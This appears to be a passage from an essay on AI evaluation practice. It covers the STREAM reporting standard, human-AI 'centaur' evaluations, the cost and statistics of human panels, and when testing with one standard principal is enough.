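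STREAM, the standard by McCaslin and colleagues, shows how much progress AI evaluators have made on reporting. Its 28 criteria apply to benchmark tests of chemical and biological knowledge. If a company compares its model with human experts, it should disclose their number and qualifications, how it recruited and motivated them, how long they had and what resources they could use. The company should also describe the prompts and other elicitation techniques it used with the model.

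The standard therefore covers the people the model is compared with in more detail than the people who would use the model. Its questions about participants' proficiency with AI appear only in an appendix of preliminary advice on uplift studies. The main checklist would be easy to extend, because most of what McCaslin and colleagues ask about a human expert is also worth knowing about a principal. Outsiders could then check whether companies comply, as *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) did when it checked three companies' reports against the existing criteria.

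### Evaluating people and AI together

Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025), in *AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game*, propose making the pair the normal unit of evaluation. In a "centaur evaluation", a person and an AI solve a task together. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI should not be an imitation game*, a description of the project, lists three things that evaluators must specify: who the person is and what training they may have, what the interface lets the person and the model see and do, and how to score the result. Performance is then

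Y = f(K, L)

where K is the amount of computing the model may use and L is the number of minutes the person spends. Evaluators would report the person alone, f(0, L), the AI alone, f(K, 0), and the two together. They could also report how much each extra minute of human time adds. If an invented agent succeeds 50% of the time alone, 65% with ten minutes of help and 70% with 20, the first ten minutes add 1.5 points each and the next ten only half a point each. A manager could use those figures to decide how long staff should spend checking.

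However, the formula counts minutes without regard to who spends them. Ten minutes from someone who knows the servers could be worth far more than ten from someone who doesn't. Adding the person's competence, C, gives

Y = f(K, L, C)

and a report across a range of people would show how Y changes with C. Kulveit and colleagues recognise the problem. They call participants' skill at working with AI a particularly important confounding variable and recommend learning to measure it early on.

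Kulveit and colleagues suggest starting with real coding issues in four conditions: a developer alone, an AI alone, the two working at the same time, and the two taking turns. Besides success and speed, evaluators would record whether developers were right to accept or override the AI's suggestions. They would also test each developer without AI before and after working with it, to see whether the developer had learned anything.

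Both papers aim to change what companies build as well as what they report. They argue that tests of AI alone push developers towards replacing workers, and that tests of human-AI pairs would reward AI that helps people. It's uncertain whether a new kind of benchmark would have that effect. But the case for reporting results across a range of people doesn't depend on it, because even a company that wants to replace most of its staff needs to know how well the agent works for the few who remain to supervise it.

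*CentaurEval* shows that researchers can build such a test. Haupt and Brynjolfsson's own evaluations at Stanford were still in preparation when the lab described the project.

### Objections to reporting a range

Recruiting people is expensive, but much of the cost comes from running the tasks. Suppose it costs $100 to recruit and prepare a person and $25 for each task they supervise. One person running 300 tasks would cost $7,600, and 30 people running ten each would cost $10,500. Spending the extra $2,900 would cut the standard error for the population from about 15 points to 3.9. The difference in cost would be much larger for surgeons or security specialists, and either design costs far more than an automated test. Kulveit and colleagues therefore suggest keeping human trials for systems close to release and for the first study in a new field.

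Speed is a harder problem because a careful trial may take months, and developers may replace the model before it ends. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends fixing the model version during a trial but acknowledges that AI changes too fast for traditional experiments to keep up. Evaluators could run a human panel occasionally and test each new version with requests ranging from brief to detailed. If the gap in performance between brief and detailed requests stayed about the same, the old panel's results would still be a reasonable guide. If the gap changed sharply, or if users got new ways to steer the agent, evaluators would need a new panel. This shortcut could miss a change in how well people check the agent's work.

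Reporting a range could also make models harder to compare, because two laboratories would recruit different people. A shared benchmark with one fixed description per task avoids this noise. Evaluators can recover much of the precision by having the same people use both models, in random order and on different tasks. With 30 people running ten tasks on each model, the standard error of the difference is about 3.9 points if each person's advantage is the same with both models. It rises to 5.5 points with separate panels. Laboratories that can't share participants could each also test the same older model and report how much better the new one does.

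Any cut-off between "low" and "middle" competence is somewhat arbitrary, and a developer could move it to make the results look better. Choosing the cut-offs before the trial prevents this, and publishing each participant's scores without names lets readers try other cut-offs. The labels should describe what the evaluators measured, such as "scored below 40% on the server test" rather than "weak user".

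More troublingly, developers might use the results to blame their customers. The maker of the invented server agent could advertise the 69% success rate and tell customers with lower rates to get better at delegating. But a published harm rate of 8% among half of its customers would also be evidence that the damage was foreseeable. Evaluators can reduce the risk of misuse by putting the average for actual customers first and reporting harm separately from success. A buyer or regulator could also require the agent to pass with the group that delegates least well among those the developer sells it to. The aviation rule similarly holds the manufacturer responsible if an aircraft needs an exceptional pilot.

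### When one principal is enough

A cheaper alternative is for everyone to use one standard principal and publish exactly what it knows, how it words requests, which questions it answers, how carefully it checks, and when it gives up. Readers would then know which kind of principal the score applies to, and any laboratory could repeat the test.

Testing with a single standard principal can't show how much results vary across users, or whether the ranking of models depends on the user. Developers might also train their agents to suit that principal. Testing with three published principals, one terse, one ordinary and one careful, would reveal the largest changes in ranking and take about three times as much computing. Evaluators could change the principals' exact wording for each test to make it harder for developers to train for them.

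One principal is enough for some purposes:

- A developer comparing two versions of a model during training mainly needs a quick, repeatable test.
- An evaluator who wants to know whether a model can do something at all should use the most skilled principal available.
- A company whose software sends the agent the same instructions every night has only one principal to test, at least until a person has to review the results.

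Evaluators need results from a range of people when they make claims about ordinary customers, how much a product will help a workforce, or how often accidents will happen. They also need them to estimate how much a model would help novices cause harm.

Publishing results in that last case could be dangerous if the results revealed which methods helped participants most. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that companies leave such details out of public reports, share them with an independent body such as a government AI safety institute, and publish a statement from that body.
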